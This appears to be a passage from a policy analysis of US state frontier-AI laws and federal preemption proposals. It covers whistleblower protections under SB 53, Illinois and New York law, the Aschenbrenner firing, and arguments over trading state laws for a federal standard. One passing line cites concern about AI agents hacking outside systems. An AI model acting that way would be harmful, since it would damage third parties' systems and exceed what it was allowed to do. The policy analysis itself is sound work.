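| Any argument that depends on a violation of SB 53 | Barred | Mostly barred | Barred if the ban covers existing laws | Survives |

The claim about misleading the public is the least likely to be preempted because it holds AI companies to the same rule as everyone else. The testing claims are more likely to be preempted. The June draft exempts general laws, but OpenAI could still argue that a California judge who dictated how it tested models would interfere with "uniform Federal oversight" of model development.

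The July bill bars any state "order" that places new obligations on developers concerning risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. It exempts general laws and orders only if they "do not target" AI developers, and a court order against OpenAI plainly targets one. Even if California won its case under a general law, it might be unable to make OpenAI hire an auditor. OpenAI's lawyers would have to persuade the court that "order" includes a judge's ruling as well as an agency's directive, which is a plausible but uncertain reading.

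An order to isolate test environments from the internet would be less likely to be preempted, because it doesn't require a disclosure, audit or report. The July bill's limits on emergency restrictions apply only to federal officials, so a California court could still order OpenAI to stop a dangerous experiment.

Preempting state frontier AI laws would leave many differences between states in place. A developer whose model caused harm nationwide could still face fifty attorneys general applying different laws that are not specific to AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged risks to the public, under its consumer protection, negligence and nuisance laws, and sought up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Pennsylvania, which has no frontier law, joined a 15-state coalition demanding answers from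 OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

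## Whistleblower protections under preemption

California protects some employees of frontier developers who warn the government about a catastrophic danger, even if their employer has broken no law. These protections would probably survive both preemption bills that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan wrote together, though the June 2026 draft leaves some doubt. Neither bill would fully replace them. The protections matter because state regulators learn about frontier developers mainly from documents that the developers write, and an employee may be the only person who can tell that a document is wrong.

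### What SB 53 gives employees

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its employee protections in the Labor Code, separate from the rules on frameworks and incident reports. The protections apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against a covered employee for a protected report, or using a contract or policy to prevent one. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power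 to investigate or fix the problem. SB 53 does not protect reports to the press.

It is unclear how many employees this covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a court could limit coverage to safety staff who work on catastrophic risks or extend it to everyone in information security. The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident supports the broader reading because it includes theft of model weights that causes only property loss, while SB 53's reporting rules count theft of weights only if it causes death or injury.

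Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the removal of contractors among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors quarterly, excluding any officer or director whom the report accuses. All frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, for example through workplace notices.

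An employee may use the internal reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to find out who sent an anonymous report.

An employee who sues over retaliation need only show that her report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can also order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues.

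Lawyers disagree about whether a whistleblower could win damages under California's frontier AI law. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) reads the law as offering only injunctions and attorney's fees, while LawAI expects damages to be available. The law's whistleblower section mentions only injunctions and fees, but it preserves remedies under other state laws. Damages look more certain for employees who report a legal violation, because California's general whistleblower law also covers them.

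The state's own penalty for retaliation is small. SB 53's $1 million fines do not apply to it, and LawAI puts the maximum under the Labor Code at $10,000 per violation.

### Reporting a broken law and reporting a lawful danger

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. This seriously limits its use in AI, because few laws restrict what a developer can build or release. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are still unregulated.

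Suppose two employees of the hypothetical developer with $800 million in revenue each go to California's attorney general. The company promises in its framework that no employee acting alone can copy the model's weights. One of the two, a security engineer, discovers that the company never installed the necessary controls. The company has violated SB 53 by not following its framework. California's general law protects the engineer, and SB 53 does too if she is a covered employee.

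Her colleague, who tests models, finds that a new one gives amateurs expert-level help in making a dangerous virus. The company publishes an honest summary of his results and releases the model anyway, which its framework allows. This breaks no state law, because none of the three frontier laws limits how much risk a developer may take. The general law does not protect him, but SB 53 does if he is a covered employee and has reasonable cause to believe that the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

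LawAI worries that this threshold will discourage warnings, since employees can rarely estimate how many people a new kind of risk might kill. It is also unclear what would happen after the evaluator's report, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law.

Illinois's SB 315 copies most of California's employee section and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of those who can receive reports. It leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof and injunctions, and does not itself let anyone sue. But Illinois's general Whistleblower Act already protects employees who report, in good faith, a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. The evaluator would therefore have some protection in Illinois even without SB 315.

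New York's RAISE Act has no section protecting employees who report safety risks. An early version had one, which covered reports of activities that posed a "substantial risk of critical harm", according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Legislators later dropped the section, which Assemblymember Bores's office thought largely duplicated state labor law.

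That belief was largely correct. *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (Caffera, 2021) describes a 2021 amendment under which private-sector employees need only a reasonable belief that their employer's conduct is illegal or endangers public health and safety. The law also covers independent contractors, according to JD Supra, and applies to significant harm to even one person, according to LawAI. However, New York usually expects employees to try to alert their employer before going to a public agency, and it doesn't require an anonymous channel.

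The table shows which laws and bills would help the two employees, assuming they work in the state concerned and the federal bills have become law.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | Engineer reporting the broken promise | Evaluator reporting the lawful release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's employee section | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Protected | Protected if the danger is catastrophic |
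| California's general law | All employees | Protected | Not protected |
| Illinois's general law | Employees | Protected from 2028, when the framework duty begins | Protected |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Protected from January 1, 2027, when RAISE takes effect | Protected |
| Great American AI Act | Employees and contractors | Protected | Probably not protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Protected, because she is reporting a security flaw | Protected |

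### A security memo at OpenAI

The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shows why this distinction matters. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign agents from stealing its model weights. After a security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. In a podcast interview that June, he said the company had reprimanded him for going to the board, accused him of leaking information, and told him the memo was a major reason for his firing. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

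California's general whistleblower law would probably have given Aschenbrenner little help, because he was warning about a danger rather than a crime. SB 53 might have protected him had it existed, because directors arguably have authority over employees, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a developer stores a model. But he would have needed reasonable cause to believe that a theft could contribute to a catastrophe, which was hard to argue about the models of 2023. If he had met that standard, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have fired him over the alleged leak anyway.

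In May 2024, the month after the firing, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI later released most of them from the promise. SB 53 prohibits restrictive agreements, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes, but only those that block reports the law protects. A promise not to criticize the company in public might still be valid.

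There are no public figures on how often employees have used SB 53's protections. People cannot obtain individual reports through public records requests. The attorney general must publish anonymized summaries every year, beginning January 1, 2027, but these will cover only the reports his office has reviewed, so complaints made inside companies or to federal agencies may never appear.

### Would preemption override California's employee protections?

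The Great American AI Act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The best argument that SB 53's whistleblower protections would survive is that a ban on retaliation doesn't regulate development, because it doesn't change how a company trains or tests its models.

A company could reply that the section applies only to AI developers and is meant to influence how they handle dangerous models. It could cite Trahan's office, which listed whistleblower protections among the state provisions that the draft would turn into national standards. It could also argue that investigating employees' complaints about safety tests is part of testing.

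Courts have disagreed about similar questions in other industries. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that the airline deregulation law preempted a flight attendant's whistleblower claim because the claim related to an airline's "service", but the same court overruled that decision in 2017. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court let a nuclear worker sue under state law after she reported safety violations and lost her job, even though federal law controls nuclear safety and has its own whistleblower section. The Court thought such lawsuits affected safety decisions too indirectly to be preempted.

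The nuclear case supports California's position, but the worker there sued under a general rule about emotional distress, not a law written for her industry. The employee section would probably not be preempted under the June draft, though the anonymous reporting channel is somewhat more likely to be preempted than the ban on retaliation.

SB 53's employee section covers only frontier developers, so it wouldn't qualify for the draft's exemption for generally applicable laws. It could survive only on the ground that it doesn't regulate development. Section 1102.5 clearly qualifies for the exemption. If a court struck down the employee section, California employees would keep their protection for reporting legal violations but lose it for reporting dangers that break no law. Employees in Illinois and New York would lose much less, because general laws there protect both kinds of report. California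 could remove most of this risk by extending section 1102.5 to reports of public safety dangers in every industry.

The July FRONTIER Act is less of a threat, because its ban covers only transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53's employee section stops a developer from punishing an employee who discloses information to the state or the public, but it doesn't require the developer to disclose anything to them. The internal channel requires reports, but they stay inside the company. A court would have to read the bill's list very broadly to block either provision.

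Preemption could still weaken these protections indirectly, by leaving employees with fewer violations to report. If the July bill overrode SB 53's framework duty at once, a year could pass before the federal duty began. If the engineer discovered the missing controls during that year, the company would not be violating any framework law, and section 1102.5 might not protect her unless the company had misled its customers or investors. Under a moratorium with no federal duties, there would be no framework duty to violate for as long as the moratorium lasted.

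Once the federal duties took effect, section 1102.5 would again protect a whistleblower who reported a violation of them, because it covers violations of federal law. SB 53's own protection for reporting violations would not apply, because it covers only California's transparency rules.

### What Congress would offer instead

Section 113 of the Great American AI Act would protect people who report an "AI violation", meaning a violation of federal law related to developing, deploying or operating AI. The protection would extend well beyond frontier developers. A bank employee who reported that a lending model violated federal discrimination law would qualify.

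State laws already protect employees who report violations, so Bullock thinks the federal section adds little, but its remedies are stronger. The draft published by the U.S. House of Representatives would cover former employees and contractors, and let them report to members of Congress, who may not count as a "federal authority" under SB 53. An employee would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for her other losses.

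The draft would also stop employers from forcing these claims into private arbitration. California can't easily do that, because federal arbitration law overrides many state limits on arbitration agreements. In 2023 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that would have barred employers from requiring such agreements.

Section 113 would probably not protect the evaluator, because his employer broke no law. His one argument rests on the section's protection of "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the federal civil service law. One of those paragraphs lets government employees report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and he could claim that the draft extends this right to him. A court might answer that the civil service law protects only government workers, but the reference would then have almost no effect in a section about private employers.

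The Future of Privacy Forum points out that California and Illinois also require a notice of rights and an anonymous reporting channel, while the draft requires neither. Section 113 has no expiry date, but the draft's transparency and audit duties would end after three years, according to *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026). After that, frontier employees would have far fewer federal violations to report.

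Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill the main gap. Bullock calls it the "gold standard" because it also protects people who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. PolicyRisk's summary of the House version, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, says the bill also covers AI security vulnerabilities. That would have suited Aschenbrenner better than SB 53, because he would not have had to connect weak security to a particular kind of catastrophe.

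Obernolte himself sponsors the House version, which Samp and colleagues list among the bills that the June draft incorporates. But the draft's definition of an AI violation omits dangers that break no law. Restoring them to the definition would take only a few words, and Bullock reports that Trahan's office has signaled it might do so.

Obernolte introduced the House bill on May 15, 2025. WTFVote's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the bill's latest action as referral to the Education and Workforce Committee. Grassley's bill was still a proposal when Bullock wrote in July 2026. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first.

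The July FRONTIER Act dropped the whistleblower section. None of the nine sections in the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office deals with employees. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the bill as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework, so the sponsors may intend to pass whistleblower protections separately.

The omission is awkward because the July bill would give the Commerce Secretary power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could act on the evaluator's warning even though the evaluator's employer had broken no law. But the bill would leave it to the states to protect the evaluator from being fired for giving the warning.

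Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would all leave stronger state laws in force, so California's protections should survive them. A dispute could arise if one of these bills kept only stronger state rules and included a federal section like the June draft's, because California's law would be stronger than that section for the evaluator but weaker for a contractor. Congress could avoid the dispute by preserving every employee's rights under state law, as it did in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report securities fraud.

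## Proposals to trade preemption for a federal frontier standard

Since 2025, several people have proposed that states give up their rules for frontier AI developers in exchange for binding federal ones. Both preemption bills that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan wrote together propose this trade. OpenAI and Anthropic each accept it in principle, though Anthropic wants much more from Congress in return. Many AI safety advocates opposed the June 2026 draft because it would have required states to give up too much, but several of them praised the narrower bill that followed seven weeks later.

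### The first offers, in autumn 2025

Supporters of the 2025 moratorium mostly wanted to override state laws first and write federal rules later. After the Senate rejected that plan, some supporters of preemption began proposing to do both at once.

Dean Ball (2025), a former Trump administration official, made one of the most detailed offers. His draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would apply to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. They would have to publish a safety framework. The framework would have to include the conditions under which they would stop training or deploying a model, which SB 53 does not explicitly require. Developers of widely used language models would also have to publish a model specification, which describes how a model is meant to behave.

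In return, states could not impose new obligations on AI developers for three years in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. The federal duties would be permanent. Ball argues in *Be It Enacted*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that disclosure is a modest burden for companies in exchange for three years of preemption, and that courts can already compensate people harmed by AI.

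He based the framework duty on spending so that it would cover companies like Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't plan to sell anything until it has built a superintelligent system. The state laws' heavier duties depend on revenue, so they might not apply to such a company. But his bill would not make developers report incidents to the government or hire auditors. It also has no federal rules on pricing or discrimination to replace the state laws it would block.

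The preemption clause in the July FRONTIER Act closely follows the one in Ball's earlier bill, including the ban on "new substantive obligations" that makes it unclear whether SB 53 would survive. Ball's newsletter describes a period in which states could not enact such laws, which suggests that he was thinking of future laws. This is modest evidence that "new" does not cover existing laws, though a court would care more about what Congress meant by the word than what Ball meant.

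Anton Leicht, now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, supported a trade but thought Ball was offering too little. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he argued that a federal copy of SB 53 would not persuade safety advocates to risk their alliance with child safety groups and labor unions. He wanted at least light testing of models before release, or some regulation of AI companies as a whole. He thought preemption could then extend beyond frontier safety to other subjects where state laws might conflict.

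By March 2026, it was common to argue that preemption should come with a federal standard, and *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), described a consensus against preemption without a national framework. But people disagreed about what counted as a framework. FAI welcomed that month's White House recommendations. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that they would replace the most important state laws with "essentially nothing", which is accurate for frontier developers.

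### What Anthropic and OpenAI would accept

Anthropic's demands have grown considerably. In July 2025 it proposed a transparency standard that Congress, a state or an international body could adopt, and warned that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because testing methods become outdated within months, according to Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025). That year its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also suggested that states could pass narrow disclosure rules and have them give way to a federal standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

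Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that transparency alone was no longer enough. The company now wants the government to be able to block or deter the release of dangerous models. Its detailed proposal, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), would also require independent evaluations within six months of a law's passage and impose fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

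Anthropic opposes preemption unless a federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures in this proposal. Even then, Congress should override state law only on the specific functions it has expressly taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. Courts should resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states, and following the federal rules should not protect a company from state lawsuits. The July FRONTIER Act would probably fail this test because its fines don't depend on revenue and it doesn't require courts to read its ambiguous preemption clause in the states' favor.

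In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to preempt state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) reported. By June 2026, OpenAI was praising the state frontier laws as a model for Congress, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes that Congress adopt the requirements the three state laws share, build on them, and then preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks".

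Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before public release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to pass matching laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) says these laws could create "a de facto national standard", but warns states against conducting technical reviews or making national security decisions.

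The two companies would also set different limits on preemption. Suppose Congress passed a law on testing and reporting, and New York then revived its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. OpenAI's proposal would probably override the ban because the ban concerns the same risks as the federal law. Anthropic's proposal would leave the ban in place unless Congress had expressly taken over decisions about release.

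### The Senate draft reported in September 2026

Senate negotiators discussed a trade that would have put much heavier duties on developers than a federal copy of SB 53. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

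In exchange, states could not enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models. One Senate aide gave Rozen the example of someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. If the final list had covered only those weapons risks, states might have kept their rules on cyberattacks and loss of control.

A federal duty of care would fill a gap in state law. In California, a company can legally release a model that helps amateurs make a dangerous virus, as long as the company's own framework allows the release and it publishes an honest summary of its tests. Under a federal duty of care, the release itself could be illegal.

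Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar led the talks. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said the senators' bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it the following week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported disputes over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models.

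The negotiators had published no text by September 14, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the main dispute was over who would run the tests. The bill was not among the three major proposals that Transformer surveyed in early December. Without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell how much of SB 53 the bill would have overridden.

Another possible trade would pair preemption with federal laws on children's online safety and digital copies of artists. The White House and some members of Congress were discussing this in June, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A spokesperson for Senator Blackburn said the package would not preempt all state AI laws. But if it did preempt state frontier laws, states would lose their rules on bioweapons and stolen model weights in exchange for protections on unrelated subjects.

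### The argument for trading

The case for a trade has four steps:

1. Serious regulation of frontier AI will require classified testing, technical experts and detailed rules, and only the federal government can provide all of these.
2. The existing state laws are thin, so giving them up would cost little.
3. Congress probably won't pass a strong frontier law without preemption, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and many Republicans want preemption.
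4. The bargaining power of people who want frontier safety rules may fade, so they should make a deal soon.

The first step is largely right, but it supports a federal law more than it supports preemption, because Congress could build federal capacity and leave state duties in place. The case for the trade therefore depends heavily on the third step.

The second step creates a difficulty for supporters of the trade. If the state laws require so little, companies should not be willing to accept demanding federal rules just to escape them. Companies would mainly gain protection from stricter laws that states might pass later. States would therefore mainly be giving up the power to pass those laws, and the weakness of their current laws is a poor guide to how much that power is worth.

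The fourth step comes mainly from Leicht. He expected voters to care more about jobs and children than about frontier safety, and politicians to write laws accordingly. Unions and child safety groups had helped defeat the moratorium because it threatened laws they wanted. But they would have little reason to fight for a clause on frontier models in a bill about something else. An industry super PAC with $100 million could get such a clause removed even if it couldn't stop the whole bill.

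Opponents of preemption could therefore block it by delaying and still have no federal safety rules. Leicht wrote in *The Night Before Preemption* that delay works well for blocking what the other side wants but much less well for getting what safety advocates want.

Leicht's forecast has held up only partly. He predicted that the chances for frontier policy would shrink after the 2026 midterms, and he doubted that warning shots (alarming but limited incidents) would be enough to change this. But Rozen reports that concern about AI agents hacking outside systems added to the pressure for the Senate talks. In the month after the midterms, members of Congress put forward three bills that would regulate frontier developers and keep stronger state laws. None has passed, and President Trump could veto any that did. Leicht could still be right that refusing a trade means getting no federal law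 for years.

Obernolte and Trahan also appeal to fairness, writing in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." This is a good argument for a federal whistleblower law, because an employee's rights now depend on where she works. It is a weaker argument for a federal law on safety frameworks. When California makes OpenAI publish and follow its framework, people in Texas benefit too, because OpenAI generally offers them the same models.

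### The argument against trading

States have added to their frontier laws quickly. California, New York and Illinois enacted theirs in a little over nine months, and Illinois added audits that the first two lacked. Bullock writes that these laws were always meant as a foundation, and he expects stricter ones to follow as the risks grow. A trade now would give up those laws for whatever standard Congress could agree on.

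Congress might then leave that standard unchanged for a long time. Bullock fears that a trade could lock in a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate" system indefinitely, because state legislatures have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws.

In *AI Federalism*, Bullock uses electric power as his historical example. Cities regulated it first, and states began to take over in 1907. Congress stepped in only in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on electricity sold across state lines. It took over interstate transmission and wholesale sales but left retail sales to the states. Bullock argues that nobody could have worked out this division in the 1880s, and that Congress should likewise divide authority over AI in stages. He suggests that even a three-year preemption period may be too long, since ChatGPT had not come out three years before he was writing.

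Supporters of a trade can reply that a federal agency could update the rules without a new act of Congress. That would help if the law gave the agency enough power. The July FRONTIER Act, however, would let the Under Secretary raise the size thresholds that determine which companies have duties, but not lower them.

They can also point out that states don't always make their laws stricter. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Hochul had most of the RAISE Act rewritten, and Colorado repealed its discrimination act before it took effect. The power to pass stronger laws later is valuable, but states might use it less than Bullock expects.

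Another objection to waiting for states is that one state's view of acceptable risk may not represent the whole country's. Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein both raised this concern in 2025. A LawAI commentary replied that uniform rules and federal judgments about risk probably improve the law on average, but that lawmakers should abandon these preferences when they no longer serve their purpose. This seems right for frontier safety. A federal judgment about risk is better than California's only if the federal government makes one, and a moratorium would not require it to.

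### Why SB 53 would make a weak federal standard

The least demanding version of the trade would turn SB 53 into federal law and preempt the state versions. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued against this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, calling the law a good first step on transparency but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework, for four reasons.

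SB 53 gives California no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The 2026 complaints against OpenAI, for example, came from a watchdog group. ARI would add independent verification.

The law also sets no minimum standard. A company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. ARI wanted federal agencies to be able to set standards and enforce them. It preferred the RAISE Act as passed, with the safeguard requirement and release ban that Hochul's deal removed the following month.

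ARI's third reason is that SB 53 would be hard to update as a federal law. California passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and can revise a definition fairly easily, but Congress may take years to change a law even when nearly everyone agrees it should. The same text would therefore be weaker as a federal law than as a state one. ARI would let an agency change which models and developers the law covers, what frameworks must contain, and which incidents companies must report.

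Finally, SB 53 grants no emergency powers. A company that discovers a serious catastrophic risk in a model it has already released has no duty under the law to reduce the risk. ARI wanted federal experts to have the authority to respond.

The July FRONTIER Act largely meets these demands. It includes audits, emergency orders and minimum requirements for frameworks, but does much less to make the law easy to update.

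### One-to-one preemption and the June draft

Under one-to-one preemption, a state duty ends only where Congress creates a federal counterpart, so Illinois would keep its audit requirement if the federal law didn't include one. Bullock would allow broader preemption if Congress created a more comprehensive federal system.

This rule prevents gaps in the subjects covered, but the federal duty can still be weaker than the state duty it replaces. A federal law that gave developers 15 days to report an incident could displace New York's 72-hour rule and still count as one-to-one. A good trade therefore needs strong federal duties as well as a close match in scope.

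Bullock thought the June draft was the best federal frontier safety framework yet because of its audits and rulemaking powers, but harmful overall because of its broad preemption. Bullock predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the bill, or at least stop opposing it, if the sponsors clearly limited preemption to catastrophic risk.

Some people thought the draft already did this. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* called the draft's preemption "extremely narrow" and raised the concern that people could not make a deal while they disagreed about what the draft offered.

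### How positions changed between June and July

The July bill partly tested Bullock's prediction, because it limited preemption to transparency, audits and incident reporting. His view changed sharply. He called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws, according to a collection of reactions from Lori Trahan's office.

The consumer group Public Knowledge reversed its position most clearly. It had opposed the June draft because the preemption clause was so broad that it would have blocked even light state rules on transparency and evaluation. Lori Trahan's office says in its *ICYMI* that the group backed the bill after July as the best proposal so far, and that the narrower clause resolved the group's main concern.

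Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, called the July bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft but said important issues remained. Nat Purser of AVERI, the AI auditing institute, said she had had concerns about the June draft but praised the July bill's narrower preemption and stronger audits. AVERI still wanted Congress to change the timing of preemption. Secure AI Now, another advocacy group, called the bill imperfect but the strongest federal frontier bill to date. Leicht thought it was "actually worth going for".

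ARI changed its position less. It had campaigned against the June draft, and in July it acknowledged that the sponsors had addressed some critical concerns. But it still objected to the timing and permanence of preemption, and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

Trahan's office chose which reactions to publish, and its selection probably makes support look broader than it was. Some of the people it quoted also wanted changes before Congress passed the bill. The sponsors had strengthened the incident rules and added emergency orders when they narrowed preemption, so the narrower scope may not explain all of the new support. Public Knowledge's reversal is the best evidence that scope mattered, because the group had specifically objected to how much the earlier version preempted.

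### Objections from outside the AI safety field

Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats also opposed the June draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock found this criticism somewhat misguided because no other bill had been as ambitious. The Washington Examiner reported that industry groups objected too.

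The trade offered unions and consumer groups little. They stood to lose state laws on subjects they cared about in return for safety rules mostly about bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The draft did include better data on AI's effects on jobs and more disclosure about mass layoffs, but workers can't use statistics to challenge an employer's decision. The July bill reduced what these groups would lose by preserving most state laws on children, privacy and consumers.

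Even a narrower clause would not satisfy Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of DuckDuckGo, who wants Congress to set a federal floor on risks such as threats to national security and let states go further. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, he argues that independent bodies working in parallel come up with ideas that a single regulator would miss. The history of audit requirements supports him. California dropped them from SB 53, Illinois adopted them, and both of the Obernolte–Trahan bills then included them. If Congress had preempted state frontier laws in early 2026, no state could have enacted audit requirements first.

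### A test for any offer

Six questions help in judging whether a trade is worth making. The table applies them to the three offers that have a published text.

| Question | Ball's 2025 bill | June 2026 draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each state duty that ends have a federal counterpart? | Often not; the bill has no federal rules on pricing or discrimination | Disputed, because "development" could cover much more than the federal duties | Mostly, but some companies would escape the framework duty |
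| Does federal law set minimum safety standards? | No; developers choose their own thresholds | Only if the Commerce Department decides to write them | It requires minimum standards for frameworks, but they could be weak |
| Do state duties last until the federal ones start? | No; frameworks would be due 180 days later | No | No; frameworks would be due a year later |
| Does preemption expire? | After three years | After three years | Never |
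| Can states enforce the federal rules? | The bill gives enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission | Yes, if they opt in | Yes, if they opt in, but this may depend on optional regulations |
| Can states pass stronger laws? | Not on developers' duties in the four areas | Not on model development | Not on transparency, audits or incident reports, but perhaps on release |

The answers matter most in combination. A weak federal standard does limited damage if preemption expires after two or three years, because states can then replace it. Permanent preemption is easier to accept if the federal standard is strong and an agency can tighten it. The worst combination is a weak standard with permanent preemption, which the July bill could produce if the Under Secretary wrote weak rules.

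Some failures are also much easier to fix than others. Congress could fix the start date and add an expiry date in a sentence each, and these changes would initially cost developers little, so a sponsor's refusal would be a reason for suspicion. Setting minimum standards is harder because Congress would have to decide how much risk a developer may take, which none of the three state laws has done.

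As reported, the Senate draft would have set a higher standard than any state has, through a duty of care and a power to block models. But it isn't known when those duties would have started, whether preemption would have expired, or what states could still have enforced.
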